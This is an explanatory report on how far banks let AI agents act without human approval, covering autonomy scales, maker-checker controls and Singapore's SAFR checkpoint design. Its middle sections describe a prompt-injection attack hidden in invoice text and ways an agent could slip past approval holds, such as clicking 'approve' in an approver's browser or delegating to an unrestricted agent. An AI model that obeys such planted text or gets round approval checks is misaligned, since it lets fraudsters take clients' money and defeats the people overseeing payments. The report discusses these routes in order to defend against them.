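# Human-in-the-loop and fully autonomous AI agents: where the line is drawn and why banks keep people in the loop

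## What do organisations mean by agentic AI?

Agentic AI is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps, choosing the steps itself and acting through other systems such as a database, a mailbox or a payment platform. Each unit that plans and acts is an AI agent, and an agentic system may contain one or many. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that learns patterns from a great deal of text and produces text in response to input. An agent can also change things outside the conversation, such as a customer record, a booking or a bank balance, which a program that only writes text cannot do.

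A firm that uses an agent has to decide how much authority to give it. It can let the agent prepare a payment but require an employee to approve it before release, an arrangement called human in the loop. Or it can let the agent release the payment without prior approval, which makes the agent fully autonomous for that action, even if someone audits the payment afterwards. Organisations use "agentic AI" for both arrangements, though some definitions fit only the second.

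### The parts of an agent

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, describes the components of an agent in detail in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether built in-house or bought. Version 1.5, published on 20 May 2026, incorporates comments from more than 60 companies on the first version. IMDA asks organisations to limit the risks before they deploy an agent, keep people accountable for it, put technical controls around it, and prepare the employees who will use it.

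The framework lists eight parts of an agent. Three of them are shared with any simple LLM application: the model, plain-language instructions that set out its role and limits, and a memory of stored information it can consult. Planning, tools and protocols let the agent take on longer tasks. Tools are functions it uses to read from or write to other systems, and protocols are standard formats for exchanging messages with tools and other agents. The last two parts are safety measures, with controls to restrict what the agent can do and logs to record its actions.

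Suppose a finance clerk asks an agent to pay this month's invoice from the company's cleaning contractor. The company's standing instructions require the agent to compare every invoice with the contract behind it. The model reads the request alongside those instructions and plans to find the invoice and the contract, compare them, check the bank details and set up the payment. It then calls its tools one at a time. A mailbox search returns an invoice for £1,350, but the contracts database shows a monthly fee of £1,200. Memory holds a note that the contractor has charged separately for window cleaning before, so the model adds a step to its plan and searches for an order for extra work. It finds one for £150 and fills in the payment form. Two controls then apply: an automatic check compares the account number on the invoice with the one on file, and an approval rule holds the payment until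 the finance manager confirms it. The log records every search, result and decision, including the manager's approval.

A chatbot could have explained how to check an invoice or compared two documents that the clerk pasted in, but the clerk would still have had to search for the documents and pay the invoice. A fixed-rule program can pay an invoice without help when it equals the contract fee, but it would have stopped at the £1,350 invoice because it had no rule about windows.

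datos.gob.es (2026), a Spanish government portal, puts the boundary between generative and agentic AI at the point where a model's output begins to decide the workflow, select tools or change the course of execution. In the invoice example that point comes early, with the plan, and the extra search makes it obvious.

This flexibility makes agents built on generative models harder to test. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a market scan for the US nonprofit FinRegLab, contrasts agents with the predictive models that banks have used for decades to screen for fraud. Those models do one narrow job, such as producing a risk score, and the same inputs give the same output each time. Generative models sample from probabilities, so the same request can produce different results. Checking each component of an agent separately may not reveal how the whole will behave.

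According to IMDA, most agentic systems in companies combine fixed rules with some autonomy, and some software agents run on fixed rules alone.

### Definitions side by side

In *Defining AI Agents*, Duke University researchers Lassiter and Bent (2026) trace the disagreement over the word "agent" to the 1970s, when the term entered computer science. They treat agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions: how far a system perceives and changes its environment, learns, works without outside guidance, pursues goals, and stays consistent over time. The companies that build the leading models also define the term differently, with OpenAI emphasising that an agent accomplishes tasks independently for a user and Anthropic that a model directs its own process and tool use.

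Financial institutions and their overseers have not agreed on a definition either. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, has published two wordings, one in Greg Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post on its website, and the other in *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, proposed its own in a consultation paper, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Deutsche Bank's *From tools to agents* (2026) defines the term for general readers.

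| Source | What an agent does | What the wording says about people |
|---|---|---|
| Ruppert | Completes tasks autonomously, planning and acting without predefined rules | The agent works "without human intervention" |
| FINRA | Much the same | The agent works "on behalf of a user" |
| FSB | Plans, reasons and carries out complex goals independently | No mention |
| IMDA | Usually plans, decides and acts with some independence over several steps | A user defines the goal |
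| Deutsche Bank | Works out the steps towards a broad goal and acts across systems | No mention, though the agent stays within defined boundaries |

IMDA warns that there is no consensus on what defines an agent, and lists only common features.

Whether the invoice system counts as an agent depends on the definition. It did everything up to the payment form unaided, but the payment then needed the finance manager's approval. Read literally, Ruppert's phrase hardly covers the system, because a person intervened before the task was complete. IMDA's description easily covers it, and IMDA lists human approval among the controls that an agent usually has.

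Ruppert probably does not mean the phrase literally. In the same post, Ruppert writes that agents operate with varying degrees of autonomy and oversight, and lists action without human approval as one of the risks they bring, which would be odd to single out if every agent acted that way by definition. The phrase is also missing from the definition in the oversight report, which the post cites.

The FSB's later advice also implies that software can be an agent even if it has to ask for approval. In October 2026 it called on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The wider sense of "agent" is more useful because it separates what the software is from what its owner lets it do alone. An AI agent, then, is software built on an AI model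 that plans steps towards a goal and acts through tools, whether or not someone has to approve the last step.

Banks mostly use "agentic AI" in the wider sense, which allows for human intervention. Deutsche Bank's example is a system that reviews evidence from outside suppliers against the bank's control standards. One agent retrieves the relevant control questions, a second then analyses the supplier's documents, and a third proposes an assessment. Trained assessors review, edit or override the proposal before any decision is final. The bank calls all three components agents, though a literal reading of "without human intervention" might exclude them.

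JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 letter to the FSB, describes agents as "decision-capable actors under delegated, scoped authority" that select the tools they call, the systems they enter and the actions they take. It contrasts them with ordinary service accounts, the logins through which one program runs static instructions on another. The emphasis on authority suits banks, which already have elaborate rules about who may authorise what. The description also leaves room for approval, and the letter recommends boundaries at which an agent should stop and defer to a person.

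The Spanish bank BBVA uses "agent" even more loosely. BBVA AI Factory's *The first building block of our AI assistant* (2025) applies the word to a component that answers customers' questions about the bank's products and processes but cannot move money. Two months later, BBVA AI Factory's *From message to action* (2026) also used it for parts of the same assistant that can make an instant mobile payment when a customer asks for one.

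This looseness makes it hard to know how far banks have adopted agentic AI. In *An agentic bank?*, a feature in the trade publication Risk.net, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise scepticism about claims of AI adoption because there is no clear definition and no way to measure the return on investment. A year earlier, Quick and colleagues had met the same difficulty in their work for FinRegLab. They found people using "agent" for financial-advice chatbots and for "copilots", which draft or suggest while an employee takes the action, although neither can act for the user.

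Finadium's *Evident*, a report on work by the research firm Evident, notes that even banks such as BNY and Capital One keep people in the loop at every step when they launch agentic tools. Readers therefore learn little from the number of agents a bank announces unless it also discloses what those agents can do and who must approve their actions.

### Action-space and autonomy

IMDA treats action-space and autonomy as separate properties. Action-space is the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions to use them. Permission to read a database gives a smaller action-space than permission to change it, and access to outside systems gives a larger one than access to a sealed test environment. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach its goal. It depends on how closely the instructions prescribe each step and on how involved people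 are, from approving every action to only observing.

The framework illustrates the difference with an agent for software engineering:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Can see lists of files but needs approval to read a particular file; cannot write to files or use the web | Can browse the web and read and modify files, but only with approval at each step, under a fixed procedure, or both |
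| **More autonomy** | Can search and read any file to diagnose a problem; cannot change files or reach external systems | Can browse the web, write code, run tests and put features and fixes into service independently |

An agent can have a lot of autonomy but little power to do damage, for example if it can read any file without asking but cannot change any. An agent that can modify files after approval can do more damage, and its safety depends heavily on how carefully someone checks each request.

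The company with the cleaning invoice could hold back the payment in either way. It could withhold permission to release payments, so that the agent can only prepare them, which shrinks the action-space. Or it could grant the permission but require approval each time, which reduces the autonomy. The two look much alike to the finance manager, since in both cases no money moves until a person acts. But if something goes wrong, an agent that has the permission might find a way around the approval step, whereas an agent that lacks the permission would first have to obtain it.

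Action-space is hardest to define for what IMDA calls computer use agents. Their main tool is a computer with a browser, so they can do almost anything a person could do at the same machine by clicking, scrolling and typing. A list of approved tools is therefore little guide to what such an agent can do, and the limits have to come from the accounts and systems that the computer can reach.

### Hallucination, prompt injection and maker-checker

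Two weaknesses of language models matter more once a model can act. The first is hallucination, the term FINRA and the industry use for a model presenting inaccurate or misleading information as fact. A chatbot that hallucinates gives a wrong answer, which the reader may notice. IMDA warns that an agent that hallucinates can make a plan that cannot achieve the task, or call a tool that does not exist. The error can also grow as later steps build on it. For example, an invented stock figure at the start of a supply process can lead to an order for far too many goods. The invoice agent might invent the £150 order for window cleaning, and the payment form would look as complete as if the order were real.

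In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in material that the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or an attached document, so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions instead of its owner's. The attack is possible because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. For example, a dishonest supplier could add a line to an invoice, in white type on a white page, telling the agent to replace the account number on file and record the bank details as verified. Tools make the attack more dangerous, because an injected instruction can make an agent leak or alter any data it can reach. IMDA therefore rates an agent that reads the open web as more exposed than one confined to an internal knowledge base that trusted staff maintain.

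Banks have long used the maker-checker rule, also called the four-eyes principle, to prevent wrong and dishonest payments. One person prepares a transaction and a different person approves it, so a bad payment goes through only if the second person misses it or joins in the fraud. When an agent prepares payments, it is the maker, and the employee who approves them is the checker. In its letter, JPMorgan Chase applies this idea to agents, suggesting that some actions should need human approval or "dual authorization".

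The fit is imperfect because an agent cannot bear responsibility for a payment the way a human maker can, by explaining it and answering for it. Largely for this reason, JPMorgan Chase advises against thinking of agents as "synthetic employees" and wants an identifiable person to own each agentic system and the material actions taken through it.

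## Where is the line between an agent that needs approval and a fully autonomous one?

An agent can need approval for one final action (a step that takes effect in the world) and be fully autonomous for another. For example, a firm can let it send reminder emails without approval but require a person to approve every payment. Most published scales, however, give a single level to the whole agent, and they draw the line between needing approval and full autonomy at different points.

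Suppose a bank handles supplier payments for its corporate clients, who forward it about 1,000 invoices a day. The bank's AI agent reads each invoice, matches it with the client's purchase order, compares the account number with the one on file and fills in a payment instruction. The last step is to release the payment, which moves the money out of the client's account. Before the bank had the agent, one employee prepared each payment and another released it. The bank now has to decide how much of this work the agent may do alone.

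### Three scales of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role they leave to the user. An operator (level 1) plans the work and calls on the agent for particular subtasks. A collaborator (level 2) shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can edit its output or take over at any point. A consultant (level 3) leaves most of the work to the agent, gives advice when it asks, and requests changes instead of making them. An approver (level 4) hears from the agent only when the agent is stuck, needs something like a password, or must get sign-off for a consequential action. An observer (level 5) can read the activity logs, but has no control except an emergency off-switch.

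The level 4 agent is more autonomous than agents at the lower levels because it stops for little besides sign-off on consequential actions. Lower-level agents stop for that sign-off too, but they also stop for other reasons. Approving therefore gives the user less control than advising, although it can sound like more.

IMDA, which cites this essay, describes four degrees of human involvement and has no consultant level. In the first, a person reviews and approves everything the agent does. In the second, the person and agent work together, and the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as making a payment. In the third, it needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a predefined amount. In the fourth, the agent finishes the task without approval, though the organisation may audit it later. The line falls between the second and third degrees, because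 in the third the agent can make smaller payments without approval.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) uses levels A0 to A4 for a prototype trading agent, whose authority shrinks or recovers as the evidence for trusting it changes. At A0 the agent only observes. At A1 it can analyse and propose, but cannot do anything consequential itself. At A2 it can trade after approval, at A3 it trades alone within set limits, and at A4 it can also delegate some of its authority to other agents. Shajari does not present these levels as universal. The approval rule is a separate setting. In Shajari's example, only orders above $20,000 need human approval, so even an A3 agent would have to wait before placing one.

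| What happens to a final action | Feng and colleagues | IMDA | Shajari |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person takes it or directs it, with the agent's help | Operator | Agent proposes, human operates | A0, A1 |
| The agent takes it after a person agrees | Collaborator; consultant; approver, if every final action needs sign-off | Agent and human collaborate | A2, if a person gives the approval |
| **Prior approval of every final action ends here** | | | |
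| The agent takes some alone and asks about others | Approver, if only some final actions need sign-off | Agent operates, human approves | A3 with an approval threshold |
| The agent takes all of them alone | Observer | Agent operates, human observes | A3 or A4 without a threshold |

On Feng and colleagues' scale, the line between needing approval and full autonomy falls within a level, because an approver can specify in advance which actions need approval. Two banks could both run level 4 agents, with one checking every release and the other checking one in twenty. An agent's level is therefore little guide to how much control a bank has unless the bank also states which actions need approval.

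People also describe the choice by the person's position relative to a "loop". *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a scale by Simmler and Frischknecht in which a human in the loop approves an action, a human on the loop could veto it but does not, a human off the loop learns of it afterwards, and a human out of the loop plays no part. In all but the first position, the action goes ahead if nobody does anything, although how soon someone could notice a mistake varies and matters a great deal in practice.

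Feng and colleagues have no level for a human on the loop who can stop one payment and let the rest proceed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for software security, includes such a level and calls it "bounded autonomy (on the loop)". The machine takes reversible actions with limited consequences on its own, while a person can veto or halt it in real time and audits a sample afterwards. Payments would probably not qualify, since IMDA counts them among irreversible actions. Bounded autonomy, in which an agent acts without approval inside fixed limits and has to ask outside them, often goes together with a human on the loop, but the two are separate. A bank could require approval only for payments above £20,000 and have nobody watching the smaller ones.

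*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces today's levels back to the ten-level scale of automation in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later separated four stages of work: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can then be highly automated in reading and barely automated in acting, like an agent that prepares payments but cannot release them. SAE J3016, the standard for driving automation, grades cars by where they can drive themselves and who takes over when they cannot. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, adapts the driving levels to artificial agents, with a level 4 at which the agent has continuous autonomy that a person can override. A payment can often wait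 an hour for approval, but no driver approves each turn of the wheel in advance, so the driving levels have no natural place for prior approval. They also assume a safe way to stop. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) replaces the car's fallback with a rollback to a stable state, which is little help once a fraudster has withdrawn the money.

### The payments agent at each level

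When a bank employee is the operator, the agent works on request. The employee opens an invoice, asks the agent to find the purchase order, decides what to do about any mismatch and releases the payment. An employee still has to direct each of the 1,000 payments from start to finish.

As collaborators, the employee and the agent divide the day's invoices. The agent drafts a plan, and the employee might keep 50 disputed invoices and give the agent the other 950. The employee can correct a payment form directly, or take back an invoice if the agent keeps searching for an order that does not exist. When the employee is a consultant, the agent prepares all 1,000 payments and asks about things the employee is likely to know, such as whether a client has agreed to pay a deposit before delivery. If the employee dislikes a payment form, they tell the agent what to change. At both levels, a person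 still has to release the payments.

At the approver level (level 4), the agent settles most such questions itself. If an invoice fits two purchase orders, it picks one and carries on. It consults the employee only about problems it cannot solve and payments the bank has chosen to hold for approval. The agent is at level 4 whether the bank holds every payment or only some. If the bank holds all 1,000 payments a day, approving them at two minutes each takes a little over 33 hours, enough work for four or five full-time staff. If it holds only payments above £20,000, and there are 60 of them a day, approval takes two hours and the other 940 payments go out without anyone's agreement.

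When the employee is an observer, the agent releases every payment itself. If it cannot find a purchase order, it keeps trying or works around the problem without asking, perhaps by accepting a delivery note as proof. The employee's only control is an off-switch, so stopping a suspicious payment spotted in the log means stopping the good payments too. A bank that wanted automatic payments would probably want more precise control.

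The bank can choose different levels for different parts of the agent's work. IMDA describes how the software company Dayos sorts requests to its own IT support agent. For about 60%, such as password resets, the agent proposes a fix and the user who asked for it confirms, with no engineer involved. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem, but an engineer must approve any change. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The password resets also show that it matters who approves, because the user can tell whether the new password works but not whether the reset was safe for the company.

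### Can a very capable agent stay at a low level?

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what an agent can do. They imagine an agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same while the user's role changes. In each case, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports that the user opens, and at level 5 it returns a finished report.

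Lassiter and Bent describe another scale, by Morris and colleagues, in which autonomy rises with how general a system's abilities are. It runs from AI as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an "agent", a term that applies only to fully autonomous systems. Lassiter and Bent point out that this departs from the word's older meaning and that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

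Feng and colleagues are right that an agent's autonomy can be set separately from its ability, since a bank can require any agent to get approval, however able it is. Their scenarios cannot show whether the agent would still be useful. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence from ExxonMobil, where they work. They give separate scores, each from 1 to 5, for what a system can do and what the company permits it to do, and describe two systems that the company runs one level below their ability.

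One of these systems finds gaps in sensor data from drilling, works out the cause and starts a job to fill them. It could run the whole sequence alone, but a supervisor approves consequential steps because a bad repair job can corrupt other systems that use the data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. ExxonMobil only lets it give advice, partly because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record and engineers cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

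So a company may find it worthwhile to run a capable agent at a lower level of autonomy. But Zheng and colleagues give no figures for time saved or errors avoided at either level, so what a company gives up by restricting the agent remains unknown. In their scheme, capability and permission are also not fully independent, because a system's capability sets the highest level of permission it can receive. A firm can always grant less autonomy than an agent could handle, but granting more is defensible only for narrow tasks.

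Feng and colleagues' proposal for measuring autonomy doesn't fit well with their argument. An evaluator would run the agent alone on a set of tasks, then add human help until it reached a passing score. An agent that passed alone would count as level 5. But this measures how much help the agent needs, which depends largely on its capability, rather than how often its owner makes it ask for approval. The payments agent might be rated level 5 even if the bank held every payment for approval.

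How much staff time a bank gives up by requiring approval depends mainly on how much of the work comes before the final action. Suppose a bank handles 1,000 payments a day, and each takes one employee ten minutes to prepare and a colleague two minutes to check and release. That is 200 hours of work. An agent that prepares the payments but releases none of them would save about 167 hours. Full autonomy would save only the remaining 33, and it would remove the check.

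Some designs require a person's approval only for the last step. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents, has an "act with approval" level that requires a person to agree to each consequential external action, but not to retrieval, reasoning or preparation. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for scientific computing in which agents freely read logs and edit a user's project files. Submitting a workflow, which starts the computation, always requires confirmation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

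Approval is a much greater burden when the checker has to redo the work, or when a delay of minutes defeats the purpose, as it can in trading. Checking 100,000 payments a day at two minutes each would occupy more than 400 people, and IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. Feng and colleagues add that a person who cannot follow very complex material may make the result worse by intervening. Supplier invoices are seldom that hard to follow, so a very capable payments agent can still require approval and keep most of its value, at least at 1,000 payments a day.

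### Cases that blur the line

An approval limit of £20,000 puts a human in the loop for payments above it and leaves smaller ones fully autonomous, so the agent as a whole has bounded autonomy. IMDA suggests that users could set their own limits. One client might want to approve anything above £5,000 and another only payments above £50,000. But a limit on single payments does not cap the total loss. Five false invoices for £19,000 each would take £95,000 without needing approval. Shajari's trading rules also allow for caps on the number of orders in a period and on the daily loss, and a bank could similarly cap the daily total paid to each supplier.

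An agent whose actions go ahead unless someone vetoes them in time is fully autonomous, even though the veto window can look like an approval step. Suppose a bank displays each payment for 30 minutes and then releases it unless an employee objects. If 1,000 payments are spread evenly over an eight-hour day and the employee leaves for an hour, about 62 payments will appear and go out before anyone has seen them. The human is on the loop, able to stop payments but not required to approve them. If the payments lapsed after 30 minutes unless the employee approved them, the same screen would put a human in the loop.

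Software settings can hide this difference. Cihon and colleagues examined AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, in which a developer can set an agent to seek human input "always". The agent then asks after every step and stays blocked until someone responds, but if the developer has also given it an automatic reply, it may continue after a delay. IMDA recommends denying the action by default when the human supervisor can't be reached.

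Approving a whole batch counts as prior approval, since no money moves before the employee clicks, but what the employee has agreed to depends on what the screen shows. An employee who sees only "1,000 payments, £6.2 million" is still in the loop, but could hardly notice that a fraudster had changed one supplier's account number, because the total would be the same. A list of payees, amounts and accounts, with new account numbers at the top and a way to remove single payments, lets the employee check the batch and reject part of it. The agent must also be unable to change the batch after the employee approves it.

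An organisation can also approve a plan before the agent prepares any payments. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that sets the employee records the agent can use, the mandatory contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. The system blocks anything outside those terms. The director does not approve each salary, but the terms leave the agent little to decide because the company already knows whom it employs and what it pays them.

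The same method gives the bank much weaker control over supplier payments. In the morning an employee might approve a plan to pay every invoice that comes within 2% of its purchase order and names an account already on file. The invoices arrive during the day, so the employee approves the plan without knowing the payees or the amounts. That approval grants the agent bounded autonomy, whereas approving a plan that listed every payee, account and amount would in effect approve the payments themselves. Zheng and colleagues say that at their fourth level of permission, where people set goals and limits in advance and do not approve individual actions, failures come more often from mistakes in the design than from mistakes in execution.

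A standing permission works like a plan with no end date. In Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's examples, a user's approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval of a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy can still ask again if a later command looks suspicious. At the bank, the equivalent would be an "always pay this supplier" button, where one approval gives the agent bounded autonomy over every later invoice from that supplier.

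The last case is approval by another AI. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI, so an agent could be at their approver level even if a second agent grants every approval. Shajari's A2 likewise allows "equivalent external confirmation" in place of a human's. Suppose the bank's second agent checks all 1,000 payments and releases those it accepts. It may well catch errors, especially if it compares the account numbers with a source the first agent didn't use. But no person has agreed to any payment, so the two agents together are fully autonomous. Hidden instructions in an invoice could also deceive both agents if they use the same model and both read it. IMDA lists agents that monitor other agents as a complement to human oversight.

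A system can include a person and still do its work without approval. Among ten applications built with AutoGen, Cihon and colleagues found two in which one component required a human but the components that carried out the work did not. They also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click, and suggest that the answer may depend on which actions require approval. If the payments agent asked an employee to confirm a hundred searches and file names a day but released the money without asking, it would still be fully autonomous in the step that matters.

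## How does a human checkpoint before a final action work?

A checkpoint is a hold that software places on an agent's proposed action until someone approves or refuses it. In the payments example, the agent fills in a payment instruction and asks to release it, and the money stays in the client's account until an employee approves. That approval protects the client only if the software shows the employee the right details beforehand and then makes the payment exactly as shown.

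### From proposal to payment

Suppose an agent is about to pay £36,500 to a supplier of machine parts, which is above the bank's £20,000 approval limit. It calls the payment tool with the payee, account number, amount and invoice reference. Under *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for connecting agents to company software, the system saves a snapshot of the whole request and sends an approval request to the person named in the tool's policy. It suspends the payment and notifies the agent of the delay, so the agent can work on other invoices. If the approver agrees, the system resumes from the snapshot, so the agent cannot rewrite the request with, for example, a different account number. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the reasons.

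Software should run some checks before the approver sees anything, because it can establish faster than a person whether the agent is on the bank's register, whether it may act for this client and whether the day's payments are still within the limit. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) puts deny rules first, and these override everything else. Allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and whatever remains goes to a person, so a person reviews any action that nobody foresaw.

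After a person approves a payment, the system has to make sure that the approval covers only one payment. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes letting each approval be used only once. The approval lapses if the payee, the amount or the state of the records behind the payment changes. The system also marks the approval as used just before it sends the money, so the approval can't be used again for a retry after a network fault. Without that step, a £36,500 payment that appeared to fail could be sent again, taking £73,000 from the client on one approval.

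Payment networks do not provide this protection by themselves. *Payment Execution Finality* (2026), an Internet-Draft and therefore a proposal rather than a standard, describes how the wrong payment can go out even when every earlier check passes. The agent's access may be valid and its payment message well formed, but after an employee approves that message, nothing in the messaging standards stops a second valid message that differs in one field, such as the account number. The draft proposes a last check, at settlement, of whether this exact instruction may settle now.

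The system should also record who approved what, and when, before it pays. An "approved" entry shows that a refusal would have stopped the payment only if it was recorded at a gate that could pause the action before it had any effect. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) distinguishes this kind of gate from "observe-only" evidence, which arrives after the action has run.

### Where the hold has to sit

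The easiest way to set up an approval rule is to write it into the agent's instructions, such as "ask the finance team before paying more than £20,000." In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA recommends enforcing approval through system-level controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt. An attacker could also defeat the rule through prompt injection, for example by hiding a line in the invoice that falsely states that the finance team has already agreed.

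*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, treats autonomy as a setting in the software around the model, which an operator can adjust for each tool and task. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), for example, the agent writes code to carry out its task, and the surrounding system scans that code for calls to sensitive tools before running it. If the scan finds one, the system pauses until someone approves. The check therefore does not depend on the agent recognising that an action is sensitive or requesting approval.

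Some systems let the agent decide when to ask a human. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Microsoft's Agent Framework supports a policy that has an agent escalate when its confidence falls below a threshold. This may catch some doubtful invoices, but a good forgery can fool an agent and leave it confident, so a bank should not make low confidence the only trigger for human review.

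Even a hold in the payment system fails if the agent can bypass it. An agent that has the credential for releasing payments could send an instruction directly, by mistake or because of a prompt injection, without passing through the checkpoint. Its login should therefore let it add payments to a queue but not release them. The payment service keeps the release credential and uses it only when it finds a valid approval.

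*Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a case study of the banking software company Zafin's platform, describes a similar separation. Agents have identities in the same corporate directory as staff, with only the access they need, and a proxy (a relay for outgoing traffic) limits which systems a running agent can reach. Terminal 3 gives its payroll agent even less to misuse. Salaries and bank details stay inside secure hardware, and the agent receives only reference codes for employees, so an attacker cannot trick it into revealing an account number.

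IMDA adds that every agent should have a unique identity tied to someone accountable, and that a user should not be able to give an agent more authority than the user has. The second rule helps little if the user can approve payments. A computer use agent working in the browser of an employee logged in as an approver could open the queue and click "approve" itself, and the log would show the employee's name. The bank would need to keep approvals somewhere the agent cannot access, such as on a separate device.

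An agent might also get around the hold by passing the job to another agent. Suppose the payments agent can read invoices and prepare payments, and needs approval before any release. It delegates to a treasury agent that can prepare and release payments without asking. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) closes this gap with two rules for a chain of agents. If any agent in the chain needs approval for an action, the whole chain needs it. And the chain can use only the tools that all its agents share:

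h = h₁ ∨ h₂ ∨ … ∨ hₙ  and  T = T₁ ∩ T₂ ∩ … ∩ Tₙ

Here h is true if the chain needs approval, hᵢ is true if agent i needs approval, and Tᵢ is the set of tools that agent i may use. The payments agent and the treasury agent share only the tool for preparing payments, so a chain of both cannot release a payment, although the treasury agent alone could. The guarantee follows from the definitions, but it covers only calls that pass through the system that applies those definitions.

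A hold also needs a rule for what happens if the approver doesn't answer in time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three options: notify the approver again, proceed with a safe default, or abort. For a payment, the safe default is to leave the money where it is. If the machine parts supplier charged 12% a year on late payments, each day's delay would cost the client £12, whereas a payment to a fraudster could cost the full £36,500. IMDA would apply the same default when an agent attempts something new for which the organisation has no approval policy.

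Refusing to act is sometimes unsafe. For example, an agent should probably freeze a stolen card overnight without waiting for a person to approve it. JPMorgan Chase uses the broader idea of a "controlled failure mode", in which an agent that cannot safely continue might pause, return to a known safe state, hand the work to a person or another process, or stop. The bank has to choose the right response for each action in advance.

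A bank also has to test whether the hold works. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose that a bank describe each agent's limits as a claim that a test could disprove. The claim fails if a documented control is missing from the running system. IMDA advises attempting forbidden actions before launch to see whether the restrictions stop them.

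### SAFR, a checkpoint for financial agents

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a detailed design for such a checkpoint on 3 July 2026. It is called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, or SAFR, where "runtime" means the moment an agent acts. According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, MAS developed SAFR with Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa.

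SAFR is a specification, so institutions have to build or buy the software themselves. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not anticipate future guidance. Fintech News Singapore describes it as an industry reference model that firms can adapt. Charltons Quantum's *MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper Setting Runtime Safeguards* still advises firms to expect inspectors to ask about it, because earlier voluntary frameworks later shaped MAS's supervision.

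The process starts with what SAFR calls a governance envelope, a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, a law firm's summary, describes the four components that handle it:

- Agent identity links the proposed action to a registered agent and verifies that link before any other check.
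- The controls repository is the institution's rulebook. It holds rules from company policy, regulation and individual products, along with the mandates that users have given.
- The disposition engine checks the action against the relevant rules and selects one of four outcomes.
- The audit log keeps a record of every decision, to which the system can add entries but in which nobody can change an old one unnoticed.

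In *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, Boksic (2026) distinguishes exact controls, such as a limit on exposure, from controls that assess things like the quality of the evidence and often yield only a probability. Five factors affect the outcome: whether the action is reversible, how much money it involves, how badly it could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. The log must include the envelope, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and its basis, and the time each stage took.

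*Article 14 at runtime*, by a contributor to a European Commission forum, describes one simple way to make a log tamper-evident, which is to include in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one. Anyone who alters an old entry breaks the match with the next one and would have to rewrite every later entry to hide the change.

The four outcomes give people very different roles:

| Outcome | What happens to the payment | What a person does |
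|---|---|---|
| Deny | The system blocks it | Nothing beforehand |
| Escalate | It waits | Approves or refuses it |
| Auto-execute | It goes out | Nothing beforehand |
| Observe | It goes out with a flag | Can review it afterwards |

Only escalation puts a human in the loop. When the outcome is auto-execute or observe, the agent is fully autonomous for that payment, even though it has passed the bank's rules. The design assumes that most decisions will not reach a person. The SAFR white paper calls traditional oversight of each action "operationally impossible" at the volume and speed of agents, in a passage quoted by *Agentic AI for regulated finance*, a page from the software vendor Akka. That is plausible for card payments, but less so for a bank with 60 large supplier payments a day, which one employee can approve in about two hours.

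For the payments that do reach a person, SAFR is meant to replace today's quite crude escalation process. Boksic quotes the white paper's description of that process as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", and adds that it comes with no deadline and no audit record.

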